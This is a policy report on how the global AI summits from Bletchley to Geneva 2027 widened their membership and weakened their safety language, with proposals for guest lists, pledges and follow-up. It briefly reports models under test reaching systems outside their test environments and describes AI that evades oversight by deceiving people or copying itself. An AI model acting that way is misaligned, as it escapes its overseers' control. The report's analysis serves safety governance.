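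Wide membership can improve a standard if the members help to draft and test it. Testers in Nairobi may find that a benchmark misses a common local fraud, and a regulator in Brazil is more likely to use a test that Brazilian experts helped to write. But drafting takes engineers, travel and time, and a country can join without committing much of any of them. If 100 countries each send one official twice a year and one country sends 20 engineers to every meeting, those engineers will write most of the text. An equal vote at the end does little to correct this, because by then the other countries can mostly just accept the draft or delay it.

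A standard developed under Chinese leadership can still be good. Chinese developers might take a test written by Chinese experts more seriously than they have taken the Seoul promises, and that could improve safety more than another dozen signatures on a declaration. But whoever writes a benchmark also decides what counts as safe, and may leave out risks that embarrass their own government or companies.

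The EU used a different arrangement for its Code. There were more than 1,400 participants, and the 13 experts received over 1,600 written submissions, but the participants did not have to agree on a text. Many people could therefore point out mistakes without each having a veto. The arrangement also gave the experts a great deal of power, which they could exercise because a legislature had already set the duties, whereas a summit host has no such law to rely on.

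### The American order on early access

The United States has taken a separate path. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, its delegation called for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release.

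The order requires nothing of companies and explicitly rules out compulsory licences or permits. It does give officials tasks, such as requiring the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives only a consultative role to NIST, which houses the institute that already tests unreleased models.

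Officials finished the framework for the scheme by their August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government did not release the text or the measures it would use, or say when testing would begin. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether companies have agreed to anything they weren't already doing. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to publish the framework.

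The summits may have contributed slightly to the order. The American testing institute, which dates from the Bletchley summit, already had access agreements with five developers, which probably made a 30-day window easier to accept. However, the order sidelined the institute's parent agency, and the administration that issued it had just rejected global governance in New Delhi. Domestic concern about cyberattacks explains the order's content better than the summits do.

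### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. The companies promised four layers of control, which resemble the division of responsibilities in the EU Code.

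| White House Accord, September 2026 | Closest part of the EU Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment | Executives who run research or products manage the risks they create |
| An internal team checks that the controls work | An executive with no role in research or products monitors the risks |
| An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well | Internal auditors, and outside ones where appropriate, report to the board |
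| An independent board committee oversees the work | A board committee or another independent body oversees the work |

The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because banks have long divided risk management in a similar way. The companies' promise to ensure that their models don't break into other systems in unintended ways has a more obvious origin. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

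The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a passage saying it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. The text also lets each company choose its auditor and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, does not specify a single method of testing, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

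The Accord brought in no new companies, since all six had already signed the Seoul commitments. It goes further than Seoul on the role of the board and on auditing, where Seoul signatories only had to explain what part outsiders play. These additions matter because SaferAI had found that most companies' frameworks were weak on governance. The Accord is weaker than Seoul on halting development, because its four layers include neither thresholds nor a promise to stop.

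One government and six companies agreed on outside audits, which four summits had not secured. The small number of parties may have helped, but so did the recent incidents and the companies' interest in staying on good terms with Washington. Companies had also made promises to the White House in July 2023, before the first summit, at Bletchley.

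## What happened to safety as the summits grew

Between Bletchley in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026, the number of signatories to the summit declarations tripled, while the passages on safety shrank almost to nothing. One explanation is that the newcomers had other priorities and the hosts accommodated them. If that is right, inviting more countries could make AI less safe by pushing safety off the agenda. But the hosts, the American government and the AI market also changed over the same period, and any of these changes could have caused the safety passages to shrink.

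### The declarations compared

The counts below include forms such as "risks" and "risk-based" but leave out headings. Signatory totals include the EU and other organisations.

| Text | Signatories | "Risk" | "Safety" | Hazards named | Main promise on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 29 | 18 | 12 | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and policies to match |
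| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 11 | 4 | 8 | None in particular | Support safety institutes and cooperation between them |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 28 | 22 | 19 | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Work towards proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 60 | 1 | 4 | Threats to "information integrity" | Keep addressing those threats and continue work on transparency |
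| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 | 0 | 0 | None | None; governments "recognize" a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |

Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, wrote that the New Delhi Declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". Neither word appears in the official text, available as the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), and neither does "safe". The Bletchley text is longer, but not by nearly enough to explain why it uses these words and the New Delhi text doesn't.

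Counting mentions of "safety" exaggerates the change a little, because by 2026 many governments preferred to talk about "security". Britain and the United States had both taken "safety" out of the names of their testing institutes, and the governments that met in New Delhi called "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI the foundation of public trust. But the only potential harm the governments in New Delhi named was AI's demand for energy and natural resources.

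The more serious loss came between Seoul and Paris. In the Seoul texts, as published by the Australian Government, ministers described AI that could help terrorists and other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to set thresholds for when such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. In the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, governments praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' promises, but left out the thresholds.

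The size of the group doesn't explain this pattern very well. The Seoul leaders' declaration had the fewest signatories of the five texts, yet it named no particular hazard. A day later, ministers from a group more than twice as large agreed to the most detailed account of severe risks in the series. This may be partly because leaders often leave details to ministers. Still, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all accepted the ministers' language. China did not join that statement, but at Bletchley it had accepted a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

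No summit has yet produced a detailed text on safety with more than 30 signatories, and the two declarations with the most signatories are the least detailed.

### What governments asked the UN for

The consultations before the UN Global Dialogue of July 2026 give some reason to think that including more governments would move the agenda away from safety. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN's announcement carried by the South African news site IT-Online.

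This division is less stark than it sounds because each submitter could choose up to four themes. The form, reproduced in the reply from the OECD (2026), listed themes such as safety, capacity-building, human rights and open-source software, so a government could choose both capacity-building and safety. Submitters could also choose safety without wanting restrictions. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, chose both safety and capacity-building while warning against overly prescriptive regulation.

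The division is also not simply between rich and poor countries. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Many of the people who put safety first therefore probably live in the same regions as governments that put capacity-building first. A summit's priorities could depend on whether it invites those people or those governments.

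Safety was the subject of one of the Dialogue's four thematic plenaries. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in infrastructure and skills, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. Risks came up mainly as something to weigh against opportunities, and the list does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

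This is roughly what dilution would look like. But a list of agreements leaves out whatever delegates disagreed about, so they may have discussed loss of control at length without reaching a common view. Protecting children from AI is also a safety issue, and a broad group of governments evidently could agree on it.

### Why a government might want access first

If a country that trains no frontier models banned the release of dangerous models, no laboratory would have to change anything. Its officials could spend that time getting schools online or teaching nurses to use a diagnostic tool instead. About 2.2 billion people still have no internet connection, let alone an AI model that works in their language.

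Restrictions adopted elsewhere can also harm such a country. If they make models more expensive or delay their release abroad, the country's people lose the benefits without having had a say. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes the summits' shift towards wider use of AI partly to the fear of being excluded by price, regulation or systems that don't fit local needs.

In June 2026 the fear became more concrete. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, the American government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Earlier controls had mostly covered chips and the machines that make them, but these covered a service people use over the internet. A security measure that cuts off a country's hospitals from a model looks much like a trade barrier to that country's ministers.

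Skills may also have to come first for practical reasons, since a regulator can't enforce a testing rule if nobody on its staff can read a test report. Participants at the UN Dialogue wanted the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, and most safety policy requires the capacity to govern it.

The argument for putting access first is weaker where the harm would be local and immediate, as with scams and bad medical advice. It is even weaker for a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, which would reach every country regardless of where the model was built. The government of a country with no AI developers would gain from strict rules on foreign developers and lose little. It may still put capacity-building first, because it doubts it can influence a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou but thinks it has a fair chance of getting a training programme.

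### What else changed between the summits

The hosts' choices explain much of the decline. Leaders at Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, so France had dropped "safety" from the name about six months before Donald Trump won the American election. The summit's organiser, Anne Bouverot, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *Leaked*. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that participants had to hold their sessions on companies' safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and that the International AI Safety Report got a back room.

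France also chose to invite many more people. CSIS observed that the longer guest list made consensus much harder but helped the government attract interest and investment in French AI. France's wish to promote itself as a place to build AI therefore probably led to both a larger summit and less discussion of danger. If so, the two changes would have happened together even if neither had caused the other.

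The agenda had begun to widen before Paris. At Seoul, just ten countries and the EU listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as related goals.

The change of administration in Washington also mattered. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists earlier American endorsements of international work on AI, from the OECD's principles in 2019 to the Bletchley Declaration and a US-led UN resolution in 2024. The General Assembly adopted that resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus, so a very large group of countries could agree on safety, at least in general terms, when Washington wanted it to. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance opened with "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", as TVC News reported. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that concern about existential risk was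 an "ideological fixation".

The Times reported during the Paris summit that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's effects on the environment or the United Nations. France kept the references to the UN and to sustainability, so it evidently did not accept every demand. The final statement's paragraph on safety is also word for word the same as in the draft that Transformer obtained, dated 30 January 2025, and in the version of the Élysée statement that EU governments received on 7 February. American officials could have got existential risk removed within ten days of Trump's inauguration, but Bouverot's remarks make it more likely that the French left it out themselves.

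Governments were also competing for investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, followed with a €200 billion plan for Europe. Bologa describes the Paris summit as a contest over who could pay for computing power. A government trying to attract data centre builders has a reason not to dwell on AI's risks.

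Companies may have influenced the agenda more directly. Alanoca and Okolo relay a warning from the journalist Karen Hao that companies are taking control of what words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" mean. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups speak on more and more panels but have little say over agendas or outcomes. This is good evidence that companies had better access than their critics, but it doesn't show what they asked for. Companies also did not all want the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", but CSIS found that none of the companies that had kept their Seoul promise presented a safety framework at the main event, where they showed new products instead.

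The French choice of theme and the American change of policy are the best supported of these explanations, because both can be dated and both governments stated their intentions publicly. Broader participation probably made a strong text harder to negotiate in Paris, but nobody has published a draft showing that negotiators removed a passage on safety because a newcomer objected.

### How a weaker text attracts signatures

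The Paris statement asked for almost nothing on safety, so safety demands probably don't explain why the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The United States reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity, inclusivity and the environment. Britain complained that it did not deal adequately with "harder questions around national security". According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text, signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, and denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement.

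A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. India's text contains none of the language that had reportedly annoyed the Americans. It does not mention the United Nations, human rights, diversity or inclusion. It promises respect for national sovereignty and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Brookings suggests this wording made the American signature possible, since Kratsios told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

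The text of a declaration can therefore affect how many countries sign it, as well as the other way around. A host who wants many signatures has a reason to ask for little, and Bologa thinks the broad support in New Delhi was "by design". If India had asked for testing thresholds, fewer countries would probably have signed, and the United States might well not have been among them.

The drafting history fits this account. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) is a revised draft from 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. Its security section is identical to the final one, but its list of endorsing countries still has the placeholders "A", "B" and "C". Countries that signed during or after the summit, such as Guatemala, can't have weakened a section that was already finished. They may still have affected it indirectly,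 if India wrote a mild text because it expected to need many governments' agreement. Earlier drafts, with each government's comments, would show whether this happened.

Britain's behaviour is harder to explain. It had rejected the Paris statement for being too vague about security, then signed an even vaguer text. Perhaps it no longer expected a summit declaration to address security in specific terms, or perhaps it did not want to be the only country not to sign once Washington had.

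### The case for a full room

Defenders of broad meetings judge them mainly on grounds other than their declarations, such as legitimacy. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. Governments may refuse to apply rules they had no say in.

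However, an agreement's legitimacy contributes to safety only if the agreement imposes duties. A declaration that imposes none may be widely accepted because it gives nobody a reason to object.

Another defence of broad summits is that they keep both the United States and China attending. Britain's summit included both with only 28 countries, so this does not require 90. But China advocates broad participation and warned at the Security Council that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", so it may be more willing to attend a large meeting than a small Western one. The United States, by contrast, stayed away from the launch of the UN Dialogue in 2025 and sent only a working-level delegation to the first session. A summit outside the UN, with many participants and a mildly worded text, is one of the few formats both governments have recently endorsed.

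Attending the same summits has not yet led the two countries to agree on anything specific about safety in a summit text since Bletchley. Experts at the July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance unless the two countries first cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond to misuse of an open-weight model.

Defenders can also point out that the summits still covered safety outside the declarations. In New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, and several groups held sessions on how to test models. Delegates from countries with no safety institute could attend these, whereas few could have done so at Bletchley. This benefited those who went, although the benefit would have been larger if ministers had had to respond to what they heard.

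### What countries might join instead

A government that is not invited to a summit, or gains nothing from attending, can now turn to other groups. One is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI infrastructure among friendly countries. India joined in February 2026. Ten new partners joined at the group's second summit that June, bringing the total to 24, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU.

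Pax Silica deals with supply, not model safety. Its first projects are modest. The State Department expects to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, beginning with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports and customs. Some experts at the July meeting wondered what else it had to offer. They thought many members had joined hoping to keep their access to American frontier models, which the controls on Claude Fable 5 had put in doubt.

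China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Fudan University (2026) reports that at least seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. China's president, Xi Jinping, has promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and Chinese companies offer cheap models that anyone can download. For governments that put capacity-building first in the UN consultation, the training and models meet that priority more directly than a declaration does.

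According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement establishing WAICO, which promotes access to AI, aims to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The word "safe" does not appear in the summit series' declaration, even though the series began as a safety meeting. But including the word commits WAICO's members to very little, and some of the experts in July saw the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments.

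Taking part in the New Delhi summit didn't keep countries out of WAICO, China's organisation, although supporters of broad summits sometimes warn that countries left outside will drift into a rival bloc. Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia are on the Belgrade embassy's list for New Delhi, and they joined WAICO five months later. Pakistan and Laos, two WAICO founders, are missing from that list, but it is three names short of the final one. It is hard to see why the summit should have kept the other five out, since they could accept Chinese training without giving up anything they had gained in New Delhi.

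The blocs are also less separate than their founders' speeches suggest. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. For now, a country without frontier developers can get chips from one bloc and training from the other. That would become harder if either government required exclusive membership for access. A summit that included both blocs would then matter more for safety, because a warning about a dangerous model might otherwise reach only the countries in one of them.

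## Whom to invite and how to follow up

The host of a summit decides whom to invite, what kind of promise to ask for and who will check on it afterwards. It can invite many guests, including both blocs, and demand promises from some of them without asking everyone to sign the same thing.

### Four ways to draw up a guest list

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing summit participants. Thirty researchers and policy specialists, led by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, prepared it before the Paris summit of 2025. Organisers of the earlier summits advised them, and one of the main authors had run Britain's preparations for the Bletchley summit.

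| Method | Nearest example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's choice | Bletchley, Paris | Quick; the host can match the guests to its agenda | The list changes each time and can look like favouritism |
| Fixed criteria | None in the series | The same members return and know what they promised | A few powerful members may dominate; criteria are hard to agree |
| Core group with guests | Seoul, with its small leaders' session and larger ministers' session | Continuity, with some new voices | Tension between members and guests |
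| Universal entry | UN Global Dialogue | No government can complain of exclusion | Slow decisions and weaker texts |

Letting each host choose whom to invite has kept prime ministers and presidents interested, because they can shape the event. But a government that made a promise at one summit may not be at the next to explain whether it kept it.

Universal entry removes that problem. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) argues for it because rules written by a club would reflect the power of its members. It cites figures from the UN's telecommunication agency showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs. However, the General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a non-negotiating forum and gave it no new money from the UN's regular budget. Every country can speak there, but the meeting isn't designed to produce agreements that bind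 developers.

### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues recommend splitting the summit in two. A core group would deal with the governance of advanced AI, which they define much as the Bletchley governments defined frontier AI. This group would set its own agenda, choose future hosts two years ahead and concentrate on any political declaration. Leading companies would join it, possibly as observers. A wider group of countries, invited by the host or proposed by the core group, would discuss how AI can serve the public.

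Membership of the core group would depend on criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, its legal power over leading developers, its experts and its regulation. Velasco and colleagues suggest 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States.

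The list shows how hard it is to apply such criteria. Only six of the 16 members are home to a company that signed the Seoul commitments, while the EU and its member states take six places. All 16 attended Bletchley, but the list omits 13 other countries that did, including Brazil, Kenya and Switzerland, and it has no African or Latin American member. Since only core members could host, Switzerland could not have hosted the 2027 summit. Kenya would be excluded even though its safety institute has written tests that the other institutes used.

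The obvious objection is that most countries would have no part in decisions that affect them. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), who work for the nonprofit AI Safety Asia, argue more specifically that countries outside the leading group should help define catastrophic risks instead of inheriting definitions from companies and northern institutions. The two-track plan would send these countries to the session on public benefits, even if they wanted to discuss catastrophic risks.

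One proposal is to create a permanent group on catastrophic risk within the UN Dialogue, with balanced regional membership and the power to commission independent assessments. This group could find risks that a core group overlooks, but it could not make developers act on them because most of its members would be governments with no developer to regulate.

A host could meet much of the objection by keeping the core group but admitting countries for what they contribute to testing rather than for their wealth. A government that supplies testers, data or a secure site for dangerous tests adds more to an agreement on testing than one that is merely rich. The host could also let any government propose a risk or a test, and require the core group to answer in writing. This would give governments outside the group less influence than a vote would, but more than most of the endorsing countries had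 in New Delhi.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a different combination, in which small coalitions work on particular problems inside a universal forum. A country can lead one coalition and ignore another, so countries aren't permanently divided into first and second class. Chatham House accepts that this arrangement can't bind the United States or China. The arrangement would therefore suit shared definitions and test methods better than limits on the most capable models.

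### How the Montreal Protocol grew

A group that starts small can still become universal. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals began with 46 countries, including all the major producers. The NUS Centre for International Law records that it had 198 parties by 2019.

The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains why nonmembers had strong reasons to join. From 1990 members stopped importing the main chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and by 1993 they had stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries. They also banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could lose both its supplies and its customers, and each new member shrank the market left to nonmembers.

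South Korea was making more of its own chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and members were considering a ban on goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992. The next year, members dropped the idea of a ban because nobody could reliably detect whether a factory had cleaned a circuit board with CFCs. The threat may have influenced South Korea even though members never carried it out.

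China and India wanted money, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to allow for those two countries. By June 2026 the fund had allocated $4.5 billion, with projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. The OECD concluded that the trade restrictions and the money worked together, and that nobody could separate their effects.

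The Montreal Protocol's terms became stricter as its membership grew. The original 1987 agreement required a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs by 1998. In 1992, rich countries agreed to stop producing and using them almost entirely by the end of 1995. This is a counterexample to the worry that more members mean weaker terms, but it depended on giving countries different timetables. Joining did not always reduce a country's use straight away. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and related gases fell by 88 per cent in the European Union, but nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India.

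Worldwide, CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021). The OECD found that countries had often phased out a chemical before its deadline became binding, partly because substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than expected. In October 1986, almost a year before the agreement, the American producer DuPont announced that substitutes could be on sale in quantity within five years, given the right incentives.

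Dangerous AI models have no comparable substitute, and customs checks can't stop downloads. The nearest equivalent to the trade restrictions would be a club whose members have access to advanced chips, but excluded countries might build their own supply. The fund is easier to copy. Rich governments could pay for testers and secure facilities in countries that agree to use them, which would also give governments that prioritize capacity-building a reason to take part in safety work.

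### What to ask the guests for

After choosing the guests, a host can ask them all to sign one declaration, invite willing groups to make stronger pledges, or ask companies for promises with a deadline. A common declaration is the easiest to announce, but it is also the easiest to weaken because the least willing government has to accept every line.

President Obama got around this at the Nuclear Security Summits by asking each government to bring a "house gift", a specific action it would take at home. Leaders of about 50 countries met four times between 2010 and 2016 to keep terrorists from getting material for a nuclear weapon. Kutchesfahani and Davenport (2018) judged the joint communiqués more symbolic than substantive and credited most of the tangible progress to the house gifts. They counted more than 935 commitments over the six years.

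From 2012, groups of countries also brought "gift baskets", which were joint pledges that other participants didn't have to sign. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* lists 13 in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016. In one, 35 countries promised to bring international security guidelines into their national rules and to invite outside experts to review their practices. China, India and Jordan joined two years later, according to the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Highlights National Progress Reports* (2016). If the first 35 had waited for every participant to agree, they might have had to accept a weaker pledge.

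The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reports that countries removed or diluted highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for over 150 weapons. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and did so by 2012. These physical results are much closer to avoided harm than anything the AI summits have produced.

However, the figures come from the host, and countries would probably have removed some of the material anyway. The White House claimed only that the progress would "almost certainly not all" have happened without the summits. Willing countries also chose their own pledges, so they could avoid difficult subjects. NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* found no new steps on military materials, and several countries refused to sign even a modest statement.

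Governments could keep many of these promises themselves because they controlled the reactors or the laws governing them, but most governments at an AI summit control no frontier model. Shipping uranium out of a country also removes it permanently, whereas a company can copy a model in minutes and alter a safeguard in the next version. A government's gift to an AI summit would have to be something else within its power, such as a testing team, a group of native speakers or a new duty to report incidents.

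Only developers can promise to change their models. The deadline set at Seoul prompted many of them to publish a safety framework, but several frameworks had little substance. The next promise should specify minimum contents as well as a deadline.

These instruments can work together. All the guests could endorse a short declaration while a smaller group of governments pledged testers and several companies pledged to use them. A government that disliked the pledge could ignore it but not block it, and could still join later.

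### Who keeps the list of promises

The New Delhi text sets out principles but no mechanism for holding governments to them, as DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out. Each host now starts with a new team, and no permanent office is responsible for checking whether governments kept the promises they made at the previous summit.

A formal secretariat would provide the most continuity, but every organization that could house it has a drawback. China doesn't belong to the OECD, and the American government distrusts UN bodies on AI. Velasco and colleagues prefer a small core team that stays from one summit to the next and works with staff appointed by each host. The past, present and future hosts would also plan together. This is cheaper than a secretariat and leaves hosts some freedom, but a small team has little power to hold a government to a promise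 it no longer wants to keep.

The nuclear summits relied on "sherpas", the senior officials who prepared each leader for the meetings. When the summits ended, these officials continued as a contact group, open to any country willing to promote the same goals. The group's mandate, printed in Public Papers of the Presidents (2016), includes assessing whether countries have kept their commitments. AI summit hosts could create such a group without a treaty or a headquarters.

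Interim meetings give people a reason to do the work before the leaders arrive. Bletchley and Seoul were six months apart, but there will be 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva, during which a developer may release several generations of models. Velasco and colleagues propose one technical meeting a year between annual summits. Countries with few specialists find frequent meetings hard to staff, so the host should hold most of them online.

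Progress reports work best when they describe actions that someone else can check. In 2016, over 30 countries reported changes to their nuclear security laws, regulations or institutions, and more than 20 had hosted or invited a review by outside experts. Anyone checking these reports can look up the text and date of a law, or ask the review team whether it visited. A company's report of "continued progress on multilingual safety" would be too vague to check.

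Even careful scoring has limits. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects promises from each G7 summit and gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure, then converts the average to a percentage. The long-run average is roughly 75 per cent. But partial compliance counts as 50 per cent, so a group would score 75 per cent if half its members had kept their promise and the other half had only made a start. The result also depends on which promises the researchers select, and it doesn't show what governments would have done without the summit. Scores for AI companies would need even more care, because outsiders can read a new law more easily than a company's internal test records.

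Outside organisations can do this work without waiting for a secretariat. METR's list of safety frameworks lets outsiders easily see which Seoul signatories missed their deadline. After New Delhi, Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* promised to track progress on the commitments from every summit and to hold regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare advice for the Swiss. Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, has followed through between summits before. It began a year-long project on checking AI systems after Paris and released the resulting report in New Delhi.

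A useful tracker would give each promise one row, with the signatory's name, the deadline, a link to the evidence and the date someone last checked it. It should keep old entries when a company revises its policy. Since Partnership on AI works closely with companies it would be tracking, a second organisation should check a sample of its entries.

### What Switzerland has planned

The Geneva summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The word "safe" is back on the agenda, but the priorities are broad enough to fit almost any outcome.

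Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the Swiss government's delegate for the summit. She has experience persuading many countries to pay for shared scientific work, which is more like joint testing than drafting declarations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda or the political results.

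Consultation began early. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) drew on a round table and 52 substantive written submissions, which it does not claim were representative. The government has since opened a programme of preparatory events, "Road to Geneva". C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one of them, a November conference on how countries such as Switzerland can depend less on American and Chinese AI. Such events let many people contribute, but someone has to turn their suggestions into a promise that a company can accept or refuse.

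Switzerland also wants "stable and effective processes" for international discussion of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Its president has said the country looks forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit (Swissinfo, 2026). The two countries could appoint a small joint team now to report at the 2028 summit on the promises made in Geneva.

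### A worked example: safety tests in more languages

Testing safeguards in several languages before release would be a good item for Geneva. The safety institutes have already shown that the problem exists, and seven leading North American developers promised in New Delhi to improve their multilingual testing. At the UN Dialogue, Costa Rica proposed a set of modest technical goals for 2027 that included multilingual evaluation methods. What is missing is a minimum standard. A company could promise that, before it releases a frontier model, it will:

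1. test the safeguards in English and ten other languages, at least five of which have little digital text;
2. include attempts to trick the model, because safeguards against these were the weakest in the institutes' tests;
3. have native speakers grade the answers or check the automated grader in each language;
4. fix or publicly explain any language in which the share of acceptable answers is more than 10 percentage points below English;
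5. publish the results by language, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The number of test questions matters. Suppose a company puts *n* questions to a model in each of two languages, and that a share *p* of the answers is acceptable. If the answers are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is about:

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When 85 per cent of answers are acceptable, 100 questions give a margin of about 10 points, so a test that small could easily miss the gap it is meant to find. With 400 questions the margin is about 5 points. At three minutes an answer, one native speaker could grade 400 answers in 20 hours. A company with a grader for each language could finish in under a week, so the time required would not be a good reason to avoid the larger test.

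Only a few parties have to agree. The companies must accept the rule, and an institute that already has access to unreleased models, such as Britain's, must be willing to check some of the results. Governments or universities must supply speakers of the chosen languages. Kenya and Singapore have already done this, and India would be a valuable addition. The other countries at the summit can use the declaration to welcome the promise, but their agreement isn't needed.

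| Date | Who acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 2027 | Swiss organisers, institutes and willing companies | A public draft and a list of languages |
| End of April 2027 | Countries supplying testers | Named teams, with questions sent privately to the British institute |
| May 2027, at the UN Dialogue in New York | Any government or group | Public comments, with written answers from the organisers |
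| 21–22 June 2027, in Geneva | Companies and supporting governments | A signed promise listing who will do what |
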